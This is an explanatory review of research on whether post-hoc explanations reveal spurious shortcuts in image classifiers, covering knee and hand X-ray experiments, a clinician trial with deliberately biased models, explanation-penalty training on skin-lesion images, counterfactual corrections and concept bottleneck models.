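An inspector who gets access to a lender's or a hospital's model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. The students in the husky experiment had a strong hint, since both of the mistakes they saw involved snow. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens without a hint. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The question is whether an explanation would lead her to the tag.

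### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

The researchers used three collections of images: hand X-rays, which a network sorts into five stages of a child's development (12,282 for training), knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis (5,778 for training), and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of only one class, which for the hand X-rays was children before puberty. The signal was a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a slight background blur that people seldom notice.

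To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to classes other than the one the signal had marked in training. They added the signal and measured what share of the images switched to the marked class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This intervention test showed them which networks used the signal before they computed any explanation.

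They then tried four kinds of heat map: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. They also tried two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels.

### Concept activation vectors

One of these asks whether a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen. The method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

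1. A person collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that don't.
2. A program runs them all through the network and records the activations h at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The classifier's weights form the *concept activation vector* v, the direction in which activations move when the concept appears.
4. For each image of a class, it computes ∇f(h) · v, the rate at which the class's score f changes as the activations move in that direction.
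5. It reports the share of the class's images for which this number is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations and a tag raises only the first, so v = (1, 0). If the score for "before puberty" is 3h₁ + 2h₂, the product in step 4 is 3, and a stronger tag raises the score. If the score is instead 2h₂, the product is 0, because the tag changes the layer's activations but not the score for this class.

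For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six concepts that doctors use to judge bone age, including finger joints and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times per concept so they could discard results due to chance. The method can test only the concepts on the list. They also tested ACE, a program that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

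### Ranking the training examples

The other method looks for the training examples that most affected an output. An engineer could find them by removing one example at a time and retraining, but for the hands this would take 12,282 training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from a single trained model:

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

The gradient ∇ℓ(xᵢ) shows how the loss on training example i depends on the parameters. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, shows how fast and in what direction the parameters would move if that example counted slightly more. Multiplying the result by ∇ℓ(xₜ) gives the effect on the loss for test image xₜ. A negative number means that the training example helped reduce that loss.

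For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, which it outputs for every patient, and a loss of ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer. If the correct answers in training are 1, 2 and 6, the best θ is their average, 3. The gradient of the loss is then 3 − 5 = −2 for a test patient whose correct answer is 5, and 3 − 6 = −3 for the third training example. Since H is 1, the influence of that example is −(−2)(−3) = −6. Removing it takes away a weight of ⅓, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 2. When the model is retrained without it, θ falls to 1.5 and the test loss rises by about 4.1, from 2 to 6.1. The formula is accurate only for small changes in weight, so it is better suited to datasets with thousands of examples.

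In deep networks the estimates can also be inaccurate because the loss doesn't curve upwards in every direction as it does in this example. Adebayo and colleagues therefore computed influence on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings explain a fairly good imitation rather than the network itself.

An engineer could discover the tag this way if she picked a test image with the tag and noticed that the top-ranked training images had it too.

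### Detection and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar two heat maps look, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table assigns all the importance to the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
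| Hands with tag: faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands without tag: faulty and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs with tag: faulty network and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The first row shows that every method highlights the tag in a network that uses it, but the methods also highlight the tag in a normal network. On the dog photographs, the maps for the two kinds of network are nearly indistinguishable, and with plain gradients the normal network's maps are closer to the ideal map than those of the network that uses the tag. An engineer who saw such a map would suspect the tag whether or not the network used it, much as in the watermark study.

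The third row covers an engineer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the faulty network's maps look like a normal network's, nothing will alert her, and they conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown tag. Their figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. With the other methods, the two networks' maps are only weakly similar, but the engineer has only one network and can't compare them. Maps from two normal networks might also differ about as much if training started from different random values.

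The blur was harder to find. For the hands, the faulty networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal map, even though the researchers knew what to look for. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers put them on the list of concepts, but it didn't detect the blur. With only the six medical concepts on the list, a statistical test couldn't distinguish faulty networks from normal ones. TCAV raised no false alarms about normal networks.

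The training-example rankings could even make a faulty network look sound. A common check is whether the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test image. More of them did in the faulty networks, presumably because other tagged images rank highly for a tagged test image, and all the tagged images come from one class.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

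| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. This slightly understates the explanations' effect. Among people without a warning, each method lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal classifier at 4, so they gave people some reason to doubt the faulty one, though 3 is only the middle of the scale. The medians are also rough, since people who had been warned but saw no explanations rated the faulty classifier higher than the normal one.

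### A trained classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human user with a second machine-learning model, which takes an explanation as input and predicts whether it came from a faulty network.

For each of three planted signals (a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second model on labelled explanations from 70 faulty and 70 normal networks, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Its accuracy on this test is the *explainer divergence score*. They had first considered using its loss. For an ideal classifier, the loss equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures in bits how far apart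 the two sets of explanations are, but real classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold.

A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The heat maps are made with integrated gradients. The two datasets are dSprites (flat white shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room).

| Dataset and signal | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
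| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the second model succeeded at least 98% of the time, even with heat maps of pictures that lacked the signal and weren't in the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these maps from which a person could tell that the network was faulty.

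The two papers reach different results mainly because they used different judges to assess the explanations. Cardozo and colleagues used a second model, a classifier trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, half of which had exactly the fault it would later have to find. They describe the signal as unknown, but the classifier had in effect learned what it looks like. An engineer with one network and no labels has no such training. The classifier could also use any trace that training on altered pictures leaves behind, and such traces should be easier to find in pictures of simple shapes than in X-rays. The results vary widely even between the two shape datasets. For dSprites pictures without the signal and outside the affected class, heat maps gave only 59% to 69%.

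Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure. They generated heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on Adebayo and colleagues' test for a known signal, against 1.000 for perfect maps. But Adebayo and colleagues report almost no similarity between random images, so the measure probably depends on how the maps are prepared. A figure such as 0.65 means little without a baseline for the same kind of map. This criticism doesn't apply to the study of 200 people, which didn't use the measure.

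Both results can be true, because explanations can contain traces of the fault that people can't see. An engineer could build a detector like Cardozo and colleagues' by planting a suspected shortcut in a hundred networks. But once she suspects that a model relies on a tag, an intervention test is much easier.

### Clinicians with a biased assistant

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model can't inspect the model, but she may be able to tell from a heat map that its advice on a particular patient is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

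The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each could read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. The first two cases had no AI advice, to set a baseline. The next six included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. In the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave the advice, according to The Hospitalist.

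In three of the six AI cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the model about one disease. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, one model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of at least 30. A third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

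The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to also see heat maps whenever a score was above 50. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer and so marks broad regions of the image.

| Advice | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
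| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect or a small harmful one. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians' accuracy would have been about 4 points lower than with no AI. The harm on the affected disease was probably larger than the table shows, because accuracy covers all three diagnoses. If the whole loss from the biased models without heat maps fell on that disease, accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points.

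At least some of the heat maps showed signs of the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which the model for the over-80s highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A rule such as "80 or over" is also hard to recognise from a map of one patient, and a map can't locate an X-ray filter that affects the whole image. The trial tested one type of heat map on written cases, so other explanations, or clinicians trained to read them, might do better.

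### Trials since 2023

In most of the more recent studies, explanations added little or nothing to an accurate model's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with both the advice and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

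The best result for explanations comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The difference was significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The kind of explanation may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an earlier radiology study by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own image helped more than comparisons with typical cases.

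It is less clear whether explanations help when the advice is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of genetic syndromes, wrong advice lowered users' confidence by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. The larger drop is desirable, but the researchers warn that the standard errors were large. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also cites studies in which clinicians relied too heavily on the AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Of the 33 physicians Wagner and Schlippe surveyed for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), 88% thought it important that an AI explain its diagnosis, but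 half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation types tested.

Jabbour and colleagues' result still holds, but some explanations may help some clinicians notice bad advice. Anyone who wants to rely on explanations as a safeguard should test the type they plan to use, with the clinicians who will see it and on the faults it is meant to reveal.

### How practitioners choose and check explanations

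Researchers seldom run such tests. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These shares are approximate, because the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and a 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers with user studies. In smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference, about 19% of papers included a user study.

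They also surveyed people who use explanations. Of the 43 respondents, nine used only readable models. The other 34, mostly academics, had experience with post-hoc methods. Twenty-four of them used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice. Eighteen said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and ten said rigorous research supported it.

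Fifteen respondents checked whether an explanation was correct by comparing it with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to their problem, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight hadn't checked, and five of those assumed the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. Comparison with expert knowledge has a similar weakness, because it tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

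Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, argue that the field should prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. They answer that deep learning's progress could be clearly measured by rising accuracy on shared tests, while explainability has no comparable measure.

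The respondents were fairly satisfied. Fifteen of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and only one said not at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The nine respondents who used only readable models were more satisfied. Seven said these models had helped significantly and two said moderately.

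## Coloured patches beside skin lesions, and training against a wrong explanation

An engineer who has found a shortcut still has to remove it. In an additive model she could redraw the curve for that feature, but a network has no single term for a hospital tag. She can instead use the explanation in training, so that the loss rises when the network relies on a feature she has ruled out.

### No cancers beside patches

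Researchers have repeatedly tried training against a wrong explanation on images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive of close-up pictures of moles and other skin lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used 21,654 of these images. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones do. The patches come from a study of moles in children, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025).

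| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | about 9,700 | about 9,700 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,282 |

A network can therefore learn to use a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. As with the thousand X-rays, the held-out images include no cancers beside patches, so researchers have to create such images to test for this. In *S²COPE* (2026), researchers inserted a patch into malignant images that a classifier had got right, and it then got 74.9% of them wrong. Some of these errors may have occurred because the edited images looked odd, but a real patient could have a sticking plaster beside a melanoma.

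### A penalty on the gradient

The idea of an explanation loss for neural networks goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and training then penalises the gradient there. For one image with the correct answer y, the loss is

−log p(y) + λ Σᵢ [ Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log p(k) ]².

The first term is the usual loss, where p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k. The second term is a penalty in which Aᵢ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, so it applies only to marked pixels. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. Ross and colleagues also include a small standard penalty on large parameters.

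Suppose a network has just two inputs, one for a harmless-looking lesion and one for a patch, and both are 1 for a particular benign image. The network computes a score s = w₁ · lesion + w₂ · patch and converts it to a probability of "benign", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a person has marked the patch, the expression in square brackets is (1 − 2p)w₂.

| Network | w₁ | w₂ | Usual loss | Penalty before weighting | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 |
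|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the lesion | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uses both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 0.07 | 1.89 |
| Uses the patch | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 7.37 | 0.12 | 7.42 |
| Uses neither | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first three networks all assign a probability of 95% to the right answer, so their usual loss is the same. When the penalty is added, the network that uses the lesion has the lowest total loss.

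A larger λ isn't always better. At λ = 1, a network that ignores the image has a lower loss than one that uses the patch even partly. The lesion network would have an even lower loss, but training proceeds in small steps and may never reach it. Ross and colleagues found that with a very large λ their network did no better than guessing. They recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal, and report that a λ ten times too large or too small makes little difference.

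Engineers normally choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation images, which they hold back for this purpose. But validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so the value they keep may leave the model still relying on the shortcut.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked and the penalty applied, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same kind of network achieves on digits without squares.

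People may not need to mark many images. In a toy task where either of two rules gave the right answer, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included marked images. If nobody knows what to mark, a program can mark the pixels with the largest gradients, train a new network that avoids them, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network avoided the squares, though some later ones used them again.

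### A penalty on the contribution

A gradient penalty can miss a model's reliance on a patch, just as a gradient map can leave a strong copyright tag blank. If a patch is so strongly coloured that small changes in its colour don't affect the score for "benign", the penalty is zero, even though removing the patch would lower the score.

Rieger and colleagues penalise the patch's contribution to the score instead. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the values in each layer into a part β that comes from the marked region and a part γ that comes from everything else. If a neuron receives 2 from the patch and 1 from the lesion, then β = 2 and γ = 1. The program carries this split through to the output, where β + γ is the network's score, and the loss becomes

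usual loss + λ Σ |β − target|,

with a target of 0 for patches. CDEP also needs less memory than a gradient penalty in a large network, because the program computes β on the ordinary pass from input to output and doesn't need the gradient of a gradient.

A program marked the patches by dividing each image into segments of similar colour and selecting those that differed strongly from what the researchers call typical Caucasian skin. This rule would need to change for a collection with more varied skin tones.

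The researchers then retrained the last layers of a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers that the network finds with the share of its cancer warnings that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
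| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but leaving out the images with patches did nearly as well. Neither test set includes a malignant lesion with a patch, so the table doesn't measure the mistake that would harm a patient. The higher AUC on all images doesn't measure reliance on patches either, because the AUC of the network trained without patches rose by almost as much, from 0.88 to 0.93. The images with patches must therefore be easy for some other reason, perhaps because they show children's moles.

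The comparison also puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it in small batches and to try few settings. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% accuracy, slightly more than CDEP's 97.2%. When the digits themselves were coloured and the test images had inverted colours, CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Even 31.0% is poor, given that guessing would score 10%.

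A penalty removes only the shortcuts that somebody has marked. Doctors often put a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other scale in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network had learned to use this cue. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues have since marked rulers, hair, surgical ink and dark image borders in the archive's 2019 collection (*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, 2026), which would let engineers penalise these too.

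### Heat maps after the correction

Rieger and colleagues also show heat maps in which the CDEP network assigns less importance to the patches. They made these with Grad-CAM, not the method used in training, so the maps are a slightly better check than computing β again, but they are still weak evidence. A heat map of an ordinary network is informative partly because nobody trained the network to produce it. After training with an explanation loss, a low score for the patch mainly shows that the training reached its target.

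A network can reach that target and still use the shortcut. Under a gradient penalty, its output may only have become insensitive to small changes around the patch colours that occur in the data. The program may have missed patches close to skin colour, and Rieger and colleagues noticed that the correction seemed to work better for patches that stood out from the skin. The network may also have switched to another feature that occurs with the patches.

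Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer is better evidence. If the network still depends on the patch, it will make mistakes on these images, regardless of how it uses the patch internally or what its heat maps look like. The digits with random squares are a test of this kind. Rieger and colleagues ran another on film reviews, after inserting the word "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. On reviews where these words no longer indicated the verdict, CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%.

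*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* blends patches into pictures of melanoma. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) instead adds a coloured patch to every skin image and makes its colour match the diagnosis only in training. In *S²COPE*, a program removed most of the patched images from the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the rest. Inserting a patch then caused errors in 59.9% of the malignant images, compared with 74.9% before. The classifier was still using the patches, perhaps partly because the program had found only 83.4% of the affected images.

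### Generating the missing images

An engineer can also put such images into the training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactual explanations for this. Their method is called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD:

1. For each training image, a program searches for a small change that switches the network's output. It uses an image generator to keep the result realistic and avoid adversarial perturbations.
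2. A teacher, such as a human expert, compares the two images and decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. The program retrains the network, and the cycle can start again.

If a network relied on patches, the program might add one to a picture of a melanoma. A dermatologist would see that it was still a melanoma, and the new image would go into the empty cell of the ISIC table, for melanomas with patches. The teacher doesn't have to know about the shortcut beforehand. Bender and colleagues report that the method works even when the shortcut matches the answer in every training image.

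As a control, they tried a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random. The network's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not from having more images. The choice of generator matters just as much. On microscope images of tissue, the group's own generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while two of the three alternatives lowered it and the third made no difference.

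With 1,000 images and four altered versions of each, an expert teacher would have to make 4,000 comparisons. In most experiments the researchers therefore replaced the expert with a second network trained on data without the shortcut. An engineer who had such data could train her own model on it instead. Human teachers also improved the network, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on simple pictures of squares.

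### Comparing corrections when counterexamples are scarce

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other corrections:

- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut.
- *Group DRO* gives more weight to the combinations on which the network does worst.
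- *P-ClArC* finds the concept activation vector of the shortcut and removes that direction from the activations.
- *RR-ClArC* penalises the network's sensitivity in that direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to marked pixels.

They used five image collections. For four of them, they made two versions of 1,000 images each, in which very few images went against the shortcut. For example, smiling people with a faint watermark appeared in eight training images and two validation images. The fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. For the first four collections, it covers the version in which the shortcut matches the answer for 98% of the images in each class. The last row averages all nine versions.

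| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
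| All nine versions | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions and RR-ClArC in two. DFR did best on the other version of the tissue task, where CFKD brought no improvement, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Ordinary validation was misleading for the uncorrected networks. On the squares, the network's validation accuracy was 97.5%, but its average over the four combinations was 51.1%.

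The ranking is less independent than the word "reproducibility" implies, because both researchers had also worked on the 2025 paper and the CFKD scores in the first five rows are identical to the ones published there. CFKD again had a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut, though the other methods received correct labels for the shortcut, which an engineer would seldom have. DFR was at a particular disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining on fresh images, but here it had to reuse 32 training images, most of which the networks already classified correctly. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per combination and came within about a point of CFKD. Generated images may therefore have a large advantage mainly where real counterexamples are very rare.

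Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcut labels automatically by grouping heat maps with spectral relevance analysis, the method that exposed the horse tag. It worked well only for the squares. In four of the nine versions it gave no usable labels, and in another only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. On the tissue images it missed the colour tint and picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures. Researchers who already knew what they were looking for outlined most of the usable groups by hand.

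With so few counterexamples, it is also hard to tell which correction has worked. When a validation group has two images, one mistake changes its accuracy by 50 percentage points, and a search through many settings will find some networks that classify both correctly by luck. For P-ClArC on one version of the hair task, removing the shortcut near the input scored best on the validation images, but removing it at a middle layer did better on the large test set. The follicle collection had more validation images, but when their shortcut labels came from the grouped heat maps, choosing the RR-ClArC network with the best validation score was hardly better than choosing one at random.

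## Models trained to decide through named concepts, from bird photographs to Steerling-8B

Designers can list the features that a network may use instead of marking the ones it must ignore. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a first stage estimates concepts that people have chosen and named, and a second stage computes the answer from those estimates alone. This design could extend Rudin's argument for readable models to images.

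Older systems for recognising faces and animals used this design until ordinary networks overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern networks and tried it on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

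Let g be the first stage and f the second. For an image x with the correct concept values cⱼ and the correct answer y, there are two losses:

concept loss = Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), answer loss = ℓ(f(g(x)), y).

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and f to the answers, with the correct concept values as f's input. The two stages meet only when the model is in use.
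- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates.
- *Joint* training fits both stages at once to the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The table compares these models with an ordinary network. The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so the researchers trained linear classifiers to find the concepts in its activations afterwards.

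| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Deciding through ten concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network. On the bird photographs, deciding through concepts lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

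### Correcting a concept

If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that estimate and the second stage will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of these labels came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but nobody tested this with real users.

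The independent model did best when the researchers corrected all ten concepts, because its second stage had learned from correct values. One joint model, trained with a small λ of 0.01, got slightly worse after correction. Its concept estimates did not match their names well, so its second stage couldn't make proper use of the correct values.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and in testing the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the concept models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appears against many backgrounds, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. The concept models still got about half the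 birds wrong, so the background probably affected them too.

### What a concept score can hide

A concept score can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a model for the X-rays with lesions and stickers has "lesion" as its only concept. The first stage gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1, and the second outputs "ill" if the score is above 0.9 or between 0.1 and 0.5.

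| Lesion | Sticker | Lesion score | Rounded score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 | yes | ill |
| yes | no | 0.85 | yes | healthy |
| no | yes | 0.15 | no | ill |
| no | no | 0.05 | no | healthy |

After rounding, the lesion score is right in every row, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. But the output depends only on the sticker. Correcting the concept wouldn't expose this, because if a doctor sets the score to 1 the output is "ill", and if she sets it to 0 the output is "healthy", as she would expect. The second stage has to be fairly flexible to do this, but the small network used in the knee model was flexible enough.

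In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee models for leakage by training them with one concept at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received only the correct value of that concept.

| | Knee error with one concept (range over the ten) | Knee error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
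| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so the single score must have carried information about the grade beyond what the concept contains. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

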